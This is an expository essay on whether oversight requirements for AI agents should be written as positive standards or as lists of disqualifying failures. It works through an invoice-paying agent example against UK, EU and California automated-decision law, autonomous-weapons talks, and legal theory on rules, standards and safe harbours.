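# Writing oversight requirements for AI agents as lists of disqualifying failures or as positive standards

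## Two ways to write an oversight requirement

An oversight requirement for an AI agent is a rule about how people supervise software that acts on its own. Regulators write such rules for whole industries, and companies write them for their own departments or put them into contracts. A positive standard states what oversight must achieve or contain, for example that a person can follow the agent's actions and override them. A list of disqualifying conditions states faults, any one of which makes an oversight arrangement unacceptable whatever its other merits, for example that the stop button does not work.

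A drafter can often turn one form into the other without changing what the rule demands. The choice still matters because rules must cover arrangements nobody foresaw and cases where evidence is missing or unclear.

### AI agents and the points at which people oversee them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, often many in a row, through tools or other software to carry out a task. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its guidance for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), that there is no settled definition, and instead lists common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, toward a goal that a user has set. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)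 describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software, which gives the model tools for taking actions at its own discretion. NIST asks only about systems whose actions cause lasting changes outside the system itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents in use, similarly includes only systems that have write access to a computer and can choose their tools, which excludes programs that only converse.

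Overseeing an agent differs from overseeing a chatbot because an agent can make lasting changes itself. An agent that makes a wrong payment has already sent the money, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does little until somebody acts on it.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, works out whom to pay and how much, and prepares the payment. It handles 400 invoices a day, and about 1% of the payments it prepares, or roughly four a day, have the wrong payee or amount. One reviewer approves each payment. In a six-hour working day, the reviewer has 54 seconds per payment, with no time set aside for phone calls or supplier queries.

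Oversight means the arrangements that let people, sometimes helped by software, check, stop or correct what an agent does. People can do this at four main points.

The company could do some of the oversight before the agent starts, by barring payments to any bank account missing from its supplier register or capping the amount of a single payment. IMDA advises companies to prefer limits that software enforces over instructions in a prompt, since an agent cannot use a tool that the access controls block. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a recent shift in research toward this kind of advance involvement, which it distinguishes from live monitoring and periodic audit.

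People can also approve single actions before the agent takes them, which is called having a human "in the loop". IMDA recommends approval before irreversible actions, including payments, though it also describes a looser arrangement in which only payments above a set amount need a person's consent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action impossible by construction once an agent plans and acts across a long task, and warns that approval at high volume turns into rubber-stamping. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes placing human decisions at defined points, according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. The invoice company does roughly this. Its reviewer approves every payment, but nobody approves the earlier steps in which the agent reads the invoice and looks up the account.

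Watching live, or "on the loop", means that a person follows the agent's work and steps in when something looks wrong. It seems to be rare where researchers have looked. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents in their jobs. Most never sought out the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the few who did skimmed it. The researchers suspect this is because the developers gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly. The developers put their effort into configuring the agent, planning the task with it and, above all, checking its output at the end. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, and all were regular users of agents, so the finding may not apply to an accounts department.

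The last point is review after the fact. Somebody at the invoice company could compare the month's payments with the invoices and look for patterns. This can show that the agent keeps misreading one supplier's invoices, but it can help correct a past payment only if the money is still recoverable. Zhu and Cai (2026) write in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that if an agent has already committed an irreversible action before it asks, the exchange is notification and no longer control.

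Zhu and Cai also observe that each position gives a person different information. Someone who approves a plan such as "pay everything due this week" cannot catch a wrong digit in an account number, while someone who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Companies therefore tend to need several positions at once, often filled by different people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital where a radiologist corrects a single AI-written report, a system designer watches for declining accuracy over many reports, and a compliance officer can order retraining. An oversight requirement should therefore be judged against the whole arrangement, including any account limits and monthly checks, and not against the reviewer alone.

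*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "oversight" more narrowly. It reserves "control" for operational measures taken before or during a system's work to prevent failures. "Oversight" is what happens afterwards or at the level of governance, where people detect failures, repair them or create incentives against the next one. The paper calls the two together "supervision". In these terms, the invoice reviewer's approval is control and the monthly comparison is oversight. The distinction helps show whether an arrangement can prevent a harm or only discover it, but it depends on how the system is described. In the paper's example, an inspector at the end of an automated production line is part of the control system if the line and inspector count as one system, and an overseer if they are counted separately. Here "oversight" covers both control and oversight in the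 paper's sense, as it does in much of the law.

### The two forms and how each converts into the other

Under a positive standard, an oversight arrangement passes if it meets every requirement and fails otherwise. Under the standard in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), for example, oversight is meaningful if people can both monitor agents in real time and, where necessary, override their actions.

Under a list of disqualifying conditions, an arrangement fails if any one of them holds. A short list might include a stop button that does not work (D1) and people around the overseer who routinely ignore the overseer's interventions (D2). If the stop button does not work, an excellent screen and a well-trained overseer do not make up for it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives both conditions as examples of "pseudo-options", where a person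 only seems to have influence.

Sterz and colleagues did not write a list. They proposed a positive standard, and an unusually exact one, because they use the words "if and only if". On their account the person doing the overseeing is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- causal power, meaning that the person can really change what the system does or what follows from it;
- epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough about the risk and about what would reduce it;
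- self-control, meaning that the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through, which a job too dull for sustained attention can prevent;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

The exact wording allows a simple piece of logic. If an arrangement passes only when all four conditions hold, it fails as soon as any one of them does not:

> pass = A1 and A2 and A3 and A4
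>
> fail = (not A1) or (not A2) or (not A3) or (not A4)

This step applies De Morgan's law. If D1 stands for "not A1", D2 for "not A2" and so on, the standard becomes a list of disqualifying failures: the overseer lacks causal power, lacks epistemic access, lacks self-control, or has the wrong intentions. The same arrangements pass or fail under either version. Conversely, a drafter with a complete list can write "none of D1 to D4 holds" and call it a positive standard.

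A list of disqualifying failures is complete if every unacceptable arrangement meets at least one of its conditions. The four negations above form a complete list if Sterz and colleagues have the right four conditions. They present their account as one workable understanding among several, based on the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk. The negations are also as vague as the original conditions, since deciding whether an overseer "lacks suitable epistemic access" is no easier than deciding whether the overseer has it.

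In practice, people who write lists usually want something narrower, a fact that an inspector can check. A broken stop button implies that A1 fails, because it is one way to lack causal power. But A1 can fail in many other ways, such as when the button works but takes effect too late. Once a drafter replaces the broad negation with a few narrow facts, the list is probably no longer complete, and the two forms can lead to different verdicts.

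### One requirement for the invoice agent, in each form

For the invoice agent, a positive standard might read:

> The reviewer must be able to recognise a payment with a wrong payee or amount and stop it before the money leaves the company's account.

A list for the same deployment might read:

> Oversight is unacceptable if a payment can leave the company's account without the reviewer's approval, or if the approval screen does not show the supplier's invoice beside the payment.

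Suppose the payment system holds every payment for approval and the screen shows the invoice. The arrangement passes the list because neither disqualifying condition applies. But the reviewer has 54 seconds per payment, and the list does not cover time. Under the positive standard, the 54 seconds matter because they affect whether the reviewer is able to recognise an error, though the standard does not specify how many seconds would be enough.

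A list of disqualifying failures can miss cases. A drafter worried about this can add a condition on time or attach a general duty, a broad positive requirement that applies even where no listed condition does. Positive standards can miss cases too. If a supplier sends the same invoice twice and the agent pays it twice, a reviewer who lets the duplicate through has not violated the standard above, because both payments have the right payee and amount. In either form, the drafter has to decide how broadly to word the rule and how to handle any cases the wording leaves out.

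The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence does not settle whether a condition holds. Comparing the first half of the positive standard, that the reviewer can recognise a wrong payment, with the disqualifying condition that the reviewer cannot isolates its effect. The two have the same content, but in this example the company must prove the ability under the standard, while whoever objects to the deployment must prove the inability under the list.

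| What the evidence shows | Standard: company must prove ability | List: objector must prove inability |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer can recognise wrong payments | Pass | Pass |
| The reviewer cannot | Fail | Fail |
| The evidence does not settle it | Fail | Pass |

The bottom row probably applies to a deployment where nobody has counted how many of the four daily errors the reviewer catches. Each wording suggests the burden of proof shown in the table but doesn't require it. A list can require the company to show that each condition is absent, and a standard can presume compliance until somebody shows otherwise. Manheim and Homewood argue that the developer or deployer must make the case that the chosen methods are sufficient for the risk, and that pointing to a human in the loop doesn't make that case. A drafter can adopt their position in either form but has to state it in the requirement.

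An inspector can find out whether a payment can leave without approval by trying to send one or by reading the payment log. A single unapproved payment proves that it can. A clean log is weaker evidence that it can't, since the route may exist but not have been used yet, so the inspector would also want to see which people and systems have permission to release money. The second half of the positive standard, stopping a payment before the money leaves, calls for much the same checks.

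Whether the reviewer can recognise wrong payments is harder to establish, because nobody recorded the errors the reviewer missed. Zhu and Cai want evaluations of oversight to measure what people detect, how well they intervene, how long it takes and how much mental effort it requires. They do not count the mere presence of an approval button as a measure. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, because a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. In the invoice example, that rate would not be enough to judge the reviewer. A perfect reviewer would reject about four payments in 400, or 1%, and so would a reviewer who blocked four correct payments and let all four wrong ones through.

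## What existing oversight rules require and rule out

Lawmakers wrote most of today's oversight rules for automated decisions about people, such as the refusal of a loan, or for weapons that select their own targets. They did not have AI agents in mind, but they faced a problem that also arises with agents: a person can take part in a process without having any real influence on it.

The rules mix positive standards with disqualifying conditions, sometimes in a single clause. Some make an arrangement without proper human involvement unlawful, while others allow it but give the organisation extra duties toward the people affected.

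### The UK Act

Section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* came fully into force on 5 February 2026. It replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision counts as "solely" automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new articles apply to significant decisions, meaning those with a legal effect on a person or a similarly significant one.

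Article 22A is worded as a disqualifying condition, since the absence of "meaningful" human involvement is enough to settle the matter. The Act does not define "meaningful", so the clause is as vague as the positive standard it negates. Article 22A(2) does require anyone judging the involvement to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person or predict their behaviour from personal data.

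An organisation that fails the test can usually keep making the decisions, but Article 22C then requires it to have safeguards. At a minimum, these must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, quotes the UK regulator as describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

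In two situations, though, a lack of meaningful human involvement makes a decision unlawful. Article 22B bars solely automated decisions that use specially protected data, such as health data, unless the person has given explicit consent or certain legal grounds apply. It also bars them where the organisation's legal basis is a "recognised legitimate interest", one of the public-interest purposes that Parliament has approved in advance. A rule for an agent that copies the phrase "no meaningful human involvement" therefore also has to state what happens when the involvement is missing, because in UK law its absence makes only some decisions unlawful.

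Parliament also let ministers make the test more specific. Under Article 22D(1), the Secretary of State may make regulations describing cases in which there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to list failures, such as approval without opening the file, or to list cases that do count, such as any review by an officer with a certain qualification. According to the Explanatory Notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025*, the power is needed to clarify the test as new technologies emerge.

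Article 22D(3) lets ministers make regulations that add safeguards or supplement the existing ones, for instance by setting out when an organisation must provide human intervention. Under Article 22D(3)(c), they may also name measures that do not satisfy a safeguard. A minister could rule, for example, that an automatic reply to a complaint is not a way to contest a decision. These regulations cannot amend Article 22C itself, so its four safeguards remain a positive minimum even if ministers add to the list of inadequate measures.

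Ministers do not seem to have used any of these powers so far. One set of regulations from 2026 could be mistaken for a use of them, because its title mentions automated decision-making. The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) explains that these regulations require the regulator to prepare a code of good practice. UK Parliament's record, *Data Protection Act 2018 (Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows that ministers made them by the negative procedure, under which regulations stand unless Parliament objects, while regulations under Article 22D need Parliament's active approval.

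The government left Article 22A vague deliberately. The minister, Lord Vallance, told the House of Lords in January 2025 that the word "meaningful" would stop organisations from using cursory human involvement to rubber-stamp decisions (Hansard, 2025). He said the government had chosen not to be prescriptive because the point at which involvement becomes meaningful is "context specific". One amendment would have required anyone reviewing an automated decision to have enough competence and authority to change it. Vallance agreed that reviewers should be suitably qualified, but resisted the amendment because the regulator's guidance already covered the point.

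A document that UK Parliament published on the Bill recommended a minimum that ministers could not lower when using the power in Article 22D(1). The reviewer would need competence, training, authority to alter the decision and an analytical understanding of the data. The Act as passed has no such requirement, so a future minister could, with Parliament's approval, provide that quite a limited form of review counts as meaningful. Any power to list both what meets a standard and what fails it carries this risk. A drafter who wants a list only to tighten a standard would have to write the power that way, as Parliament did in Article 22D(3)(c).

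Section 80 also changed the rules for the police and the intelligence services. The test for the police has the same wording, "no meaningful human involvement", but covers only decisions with adverse effects. Police forces may skip the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if they reconsider the decision as soon as practicable with meaningful human involvement.

The test for the intelligence services is much weaker and does not include the word "meaningful". A decision is "entirely" automated only if no person has an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it. The invoice company's approval screen gives the reviewer 400 such opportunities a day, so the process would pass this test even if the reviewer approved every payment unread. The test has the advantage that an inspector could apply it in minutes by looking at the workflow, but the inspector would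 learn very little about whether anyone catches the four daily errors.

### The UK regulator's draft guidance

The job of explaining "meaningful" has fallen to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is a chapter of its draft guidance on automated decision-making, or ADM. According to the ICO, a person whose involvement is meaningful should:

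- assess the decision at a point where the review can really affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO says this list is not exhaustive and that the person should apply it to every decision. The list resembles the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, with authority in place of causal power and training in place of epistemic access. It has no equivalent of their self-control condition, so it does not directly cover boredom or fatigue.

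The ICO then lists several arrangements that do not count as meaningful human involvement. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checked had no human involvement. Designing or building the system does not count either, since it happens long before any decision about a particular person. It is also not enough for a person to enter the data and leave the rest to the system. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits from customer profiles, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO classes those decisions as lacking meaningful involvement. It contrasts them with a warning for lateness that an HR manager issues after reviewing data from an automated clocking-in system.

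The ICO uses "must", "should" and "could" to separate legal requirements from good practice, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). The five criteria in the draft come under "should". The ICO reserves "must" for two other points: human involvement has to be active and "not just a token gesture", and it has to come before the organisation applies the decision, while a change is still possible. If the draft follows this convention throughout, an organisation with untrained reviewers has departed from what the ICO expects, but it fails a legal test if their involvement is a token gesture.

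These rules would rarely apply to the invoice company, because the UK GDPR protects individuals and most suppliers are companies. They might apply if the agent refused to pay a self-employed supplier who depended on the money. But the ICO's tests are still useful for examining the reviewer's job.

The reviewer does well on timing and authority, since every payment waits for approval and the reviewer can block it. It is less clear whether the reviewer meets the criteria on assessing the decision and considering the underlying data. These require somebody to read the invoice and compare it with the payment, and 54 seconds may be enough for a one-page invoice and far too little for one with sixty lines. The ICO does not give a minimum time. Its exclusions are easier to apply. If the company decided to save money by checking only one payment in ten, the other nine would fail. The monthly comparison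 of payments with invoices would not change this, because it takes place after the payments are made.

The company's limits on the agent are harder to classify. The rule against paying accounts missing from the supplier register is part of the system's design, which the ICO does not count as human involvement. But the ICO also says that when a person sets a simple rule and software merely applies it, the person has made the decision, as when a business chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. On that reasoning, the company decides not to pay an unregistered account, while the agent decides whom an ambiguous invoice refers to. The distinction depends on whether the system evaluates something or just applies a rule, and an agent that plans its own steps will often do both in a single task.

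In October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents that covers this kind of problem. It closed on 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence, five of them about automated decisions. One concerns how logging can support lawful decisions that an agent makes in several stages. For the invoice agent, the stages would include reading the invoice, identifying the supplier and choosing the account. The last of the ICO's five criteria is that the reviewer considers the factors behind a decision, and a reviewer who sees only the finished payment may be unable to do that.

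The draft guidance is not yet final, so its wording could change. The consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the ICO's *Technology* page gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. The ICO's 13 November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still refers to the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The guidance will also feed into the statutory code, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and the ICO takes a statutory code into account when it enforces the law.

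Some evidence suggests that organisations struggle with the current standard. In the draft impact assessment for the guidance, the ICO (2026) reports that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Its study of recruitment found that some employers thought a person was making the decisions when often no one meaningfully was.

### The EU and California

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. They set a positive standard: oversight has to be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture", and the person carrying it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant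 data. They also gave an example of failure, in which a person routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects an €825 million fine for Uber with automated decisions under Article 22.

The EU's Court of Justice has extended the article to an earlier stage of the process. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, a German credit agency calculated scores and sold them to banks, which then decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. So the article can still apply when a person takes the last step. The invoice reviewer draws strongly on what the agent has prepared, and if the same reasoning applied, an inspector would have to ask whether anyone influenced how the agent chose the payee.

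Article 14 of the EU AI Act is a positive standard, and it is aimed mainly at design. Providers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must, as appropriate and proportionate, be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
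- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The standard for agents in *Regulating AI Agents* is real-time monitoring and the power to override, which covers parts of the first and fourth abilities. The fourth fits some agents badly, because nobody can reliably "reverse" a payment that has already gone to a fraudster. Only a check before such an action can achieve what the article seems intended to achieve.

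Article 14 comes closest to a checkable failure condition in its last paragraph, on systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. An inspector can check a log for the two confirmations but cannot tell from it how carefully each person looked.

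The high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. It does not include paying suppliers, so Article 14 probably would not apply to the invoice company. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied the article to most listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to December 2027 at the latest, so the current text may give a different date.

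California's definition is shorter and more exact. Its privacy regulator has issued rules on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making, which means that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. All three are necessary, so the definition could also be written as a list of three disqualifying failures. As in the UK, a business that fails a requirement may still make the decision, but if the decision is significant, it must give people notice, access to information and, in many cases, a chance to opt out. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

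The differences between the rules show up in a case with clear facts. Suppose they all applied to the company, and the invoice reviewer had the training and authority to block payments but approved all 400 invoices without reading them.

| Rule | Form of the test | Would the reviewer's approval pass? | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Act, Article 22A | Absence of an undefined standard | Very probably not | Safeguards, and in two situations a ban |
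| UK Act, intelligence services | Absence of an opportunity to intervene | Yes | Restrictions on the decision |
| EU GDPR and its guidelines | Positive standard with an example of failure | No | Ban with exceptions |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Positive standard for the system's design | Possibly, if the software allows a proper review | Breach by the provider |
| California | Three positive requirements | No | Notice, access and opt-out duties |

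The answers do not depend on whether a rule is written as a disqualifying failure or a positive standard. Both UK tests are defined by an absence, yet they give opposite results. The answers seem to depend on whether the rule concerns what the reviewer could do or what the reviewer actually does. The intelligence services' test and Article 14 concern what a person is able to do, so a reviewer who never reads an invoice may satisfy them. (The AI Act places separate duties on the organisation using the system, including assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.) California's rule and the GDPR guidelines concern the reviewer's conduct, which is harder for an inspector to observe but closer to what prevents a wrong payment.

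### Weapons and the search for common ground

Diplomats have discussed human control over autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. These talks are probably the longest-running attempt to write an oversight requirement for machines that act by themselves. For much of that time, campaigners have approached the question by identifying what is unacceptable.

Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons, set out this approach in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016). It started from two premises. People broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding or awareness of what is happening, has no substantive control.

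The second premise closes a loophole in the first. If the only unacceptable case were a machine with no human control at all, a manufacturer could comply by adding a button. The UK's test for its intelligence services roughly matches the first premise alone, since it rules out only a process in which no one has an opportunity to intervene. Article 36 used the two failures to show that "control" had to have some substantive meaning, even though no one had yet agreed on what it was. The organisation then derived a positive standard from its premises, asking for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with the possibility of intervening, and accountability.

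Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, tried to draw the line more exactly. In *Staying in the Loop* (2016) he distinguished five levels of human control over an attack:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program provides a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack.
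4. A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects the target and starts the attack without a person.

Sharkey considered level 1 the ideal and thought level 2 could be acceptable if the person really deliberated about the options. He rejected levels 3, 4 and 5. Most people would expect him to reject level 5, and his rejection of level 4 is not very surprising, because a short time limit leaves little time for doubt. His rejection of level 3 is controversial, because level 3 is ordinary approval, which many oversight policies recommend. He rejected it because of automation bias, the tendency of people who receive a single answer from a computer to accept it without looking for evidence against it.

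The invoice reviewer works at level 3, because the agent selects one payee and one amount and the reviewer approves them. The arrangement could still be acceptable, since a wrong payment is far less serious than a wrong attack and the company may be able to recover the money. Sharkey's objection also rests on a factual claim about how people behave, so it would be much weaker if the reviewer caught nearly all the wrong payments. Based on his scale, the company could try having the agent show several possible suppliers for an ambiguous invoice and letting the reviewer choose. That would move those payments to something like level 2, but the reviewer might need more than 54 seconds for each one.

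Governments have not adopted Sharkey's line. The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They proceed by consensus, so a single state can block a result, but the group of government experts did agree on a report in 2023. Under its prohibition, states must not use these weapons if they cannot be used in line with international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war. The report also includes positive duties. States should, where necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and give operators appropriate training and instructions.

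Since then the group's chair has maintained a "rolling text", a draft revised after each round of talks. The 2025 version kept the division into prohibitions and duties. It ruled out systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, such as inherently indiscriminate ones, and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for other systems. The group's mandate ran until the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

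This history only partly supports the idea that parties agree more easily on what is unacceptable. In 2023 states accepted by consensus a prohibition on using weapons that could never be used lawfully. Using such weapons was already unlawful, so the prohibition required states to give up little, and they accepted positive duties in the same document. Agreement has been much harder to reach on prohibitions that go beyond existing law. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to target people. This proposal is clearly a list of unacceptable cases, yet several major military powers have resisted new binding rules of this kind.

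Whether states endorse a rule may therefore depend more on how much it would change than on whether it names a failure or sets a standard. They can endorse "no weapons that cannot be used lawfully" as easily as "appropriate training", because each lets them decide what their own systems need. A ban on approving a machine's choice of target, or a duty to deliberate over every target, would force some states to give up systems they want.

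The British debate on automated decisions supports the same conclusion. The minister and the critics in the House of Lords agreed that rubber-stamping should not count as human involvement. They also largely agreed on the positive requirement that a reviewer have competence and authority. They disagreed about whether to write both points into the Act, where they would bind everyone, or leave them to the regulator's guidance.

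The wording of the positive standard for weapons was still in dispute in 2025. Campaigners and many states want "meaningful human control", while United States policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US wording allows a commander to exercise judgement when deploying a weapon and leave the choice of individual targets to the machine. The rolling text included both "judgement" and "control" without settling how much of either a person must have at the moment of attack. States had also not agreed whether to make the result a binding treaty or whether to prohibit systems that target people.

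## Choosing between a standard and a list, and the loopholes each leaves

A drafter has to decide whether to describe good or bad oversight, and how much to settle before anyone deploys an agent. Legal theorists have written mostly about the second decision. Their work explains much of a list's appeal, but it supports specific wording in general, whether that wording describes good oversight or bad.

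### Rules, standards and what they cost

Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards, whose content is set afterwards, when a court or regulator judges what they did. In Kaplow's example, a rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard bans the release of "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide, after a spill, whether the chemical was hazardous.

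This distinction cuts across positive and negative wording, as four requirements for the invoice agent show.

| | Content settled in advance (rule) | Content left to whoever judges (standard) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive wording | The approval screen must show the supplier's invoice beside the payment | The reviewer must be able to recognise a wrong payment |
| Negative wording | Oversight is unacceptable if a payment can leave without the reviewer's approval | Oversight is unacceptable if the reviewer has no meaningful involvement |

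People who want a list of disqualifying failures because it is easy to check could get much of that benefit from positive rules. They would get little of it from a list if the failures are vaguely defined.

A vague standard can also turn into a list over time. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, imagines a law that requires landlords to provide "habitable" flats. A court decides that a flat without heating is not habitable. If later courts treat that decision as binding, lack of heating becomes a disqualifying condition, while insects and leaky roofs still have to be judged case by case. A regulator that published its decisions on AI agents could build up a list of failures in the same way, without having to foresee them all. Kaplow is less keen on waiting for cases, because people have no clear guidance in the meantime and a study could often have settled the question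 sooner.

Rules take more work to write, because somebody has to find out which chemicals are dangerous, and in what amounts, before listing them. Standards take more work to apply, because each company has to predict what a court will decide and each court has to work out the answer for itself. Kaplow concludes that rules do best where the same conduct comes up often, as with the many small dry cleaners that dispose of the same fluids, and standards where any particular situation is rare. Paying invoices with agents is probably more like dry cleaning, since many companies pay invoices in much the same way.

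Suppose it would cost a regulator £200,000 to write a list of disqualifying conditions for invoice agents. Judging one deployment costs £5,000 under a vague standard, mostly for experts' time, and £500 under the list. The list saves £4,500 per deployment, so it pays for itself by the 45th.

That calculation assumes that both forms give equally good verdicts. A list wrongly fails some companies and wrongly passes others. If it disqualifies any approval screen that does not show the invoice, it fails a company whose reviewer has the invoice open on a second monitor. It also passes a company whose screen shows the invoice but whose reviewer has too little time to read it, the gap already found in the invoice company's list. A standard can avoid both mistakes if the person judging applies it well. But Kaplow points out that people put limited effort into a judgement, so a detailed rule may in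 practice take more into account than a standard does.

The cost of errors can change the result. Suppose approving a bad arrangement costs £50,000 on average in lost payments, and ignore the cost of rejecting good ones.

| Bad arrangements approved, per 100 deployments judged | Extra cost of errors under the list, per deployment | Net saving from the list, per deployment | The list pays from |
|---|---|---|---|
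| Same number under both | £0 | £4,500 | 45th deployment |
| Standard 4, list 10 | £3,000 | £1,500 | 134th deployment |
| Standard 4, list 15 | £5,500 | −£1,000 | Never |
| Standard 12, list 10 | −£1,000 | £5,500 | 37th deployment |

With these figures, the list stops saving money once it approves nine more bad arrangements per hundred than the standard would. If each wrong approval cost £500,000, fewer than one extra per hundred would cancel the saving. A cheap list therefore suits only agents whose mistakes are small or recoverable, unless the drafter has good reason to think it catches nearly everything a careful expert would.

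The number of formal judgements understates how often people use a rule. Kaplow notes that a rule may lead countless people to comply cheaply without any case reaching a court. If inspectors judge only 30 invoice agents but 500 companies use the list to set up their own, the list may well be worth writing. Frequent change makes a list harder to justify. Korobkin observes that a standard can adapt as technology improves, while somebody has to pay to amend a rule. If changes in agents forced the regulator to spend another £200,000 on the list every two years, it would need 45 deployments in each two-year period to justify the expense.

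The invoice company has one agent, so it would lose money by commissioning such a list. It could use a published list, or write a few conditions of its own and accept that they won't cover every failure.

### Safe harbours and sure shipwrecks

Many laws specify in advance how only some conduct will be judged. *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (Morse 2016) distinguishes safe harbours, which name conduct that definitely complies, from "sure shipwrecks", which name conduct that definitely does not. A law can add either one to a vague standard that governs everything else, and Morse argues that the two give people different incentives.

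A disqualifying condition with a general duty behind it is called a "sure shipwreck". It creates different incentives from a safe harbour, which guarantees that anyone who meets its condition complies. Suppose a regulator sets a safe harbour for oversight of an invoice agent at 60 seconds or more of reviewer time per payment. The invoice company, which gives its reviewer 54 seconds, would have a strong reason to move up to 60. But a company that gives its reviewer 90 seconds would have a reason to cut to 60, because it could save money and still be certain of passing. University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025) reports Morse's own illustration that if the government tells lobbyists nobody will question them for spending up to $10 on food and drink for an official, they will tend to spend exactly $10.

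Suppose the regulator instead declares oversight unacceptable if the reviewer has less than 30 seconds, and keeps a general duty to oversee the agent effectively. A company that gives reviewers 20 seconds would have to allow more time, but 31 seconds might not be enough, because an inspector could still find it too short under the general duty. Companies would probably choose different review times above 30 seconds, depending on what they think the duty requires and how much risk they will accept. A company that already allows 90 seconds would have little reason to change.

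This depends on the general duty. Without it, a company at 31 seconds complies as fully as one at 90 seconds. Any conduct not on the list becomes a safe harbour, so companies have a reason to do only slightly better than the listed failures.

People do stay just short of a line when crossing it has consequences they want to avoid. US federal employees face restrictions on the jobs they can take after leaving government, but only if their base salary exceeds a threshold. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined payroll data on 22 million employees and found that salaries bunched just below the threshold, mainly in agencies with broad regulatory powers. The researchers think employees stayed below it deliberately to keep private-sector jobs open. An employee just under the threshold escapes the restrictions completely, much as a company that narrowly avoids every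 listed failure would pass under a list with no general duty. The study is about pay, though, and adjusting oversight may be easier or harder for a company than keeping a salary down is for an employee.

A safe harbour can also harm people outside it. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that having 8.5% or less of their students in special education would not raise an audit flag. The agency had not made a higher share illegal. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%, according to the University of Texas School of Law. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand. Morse (2025) argues in *The Truth About Safe Harbors* that such harm is especially likely when intermediaries apply the safe harbour, partly because they dislike risk and checking cases outside it costs them money.

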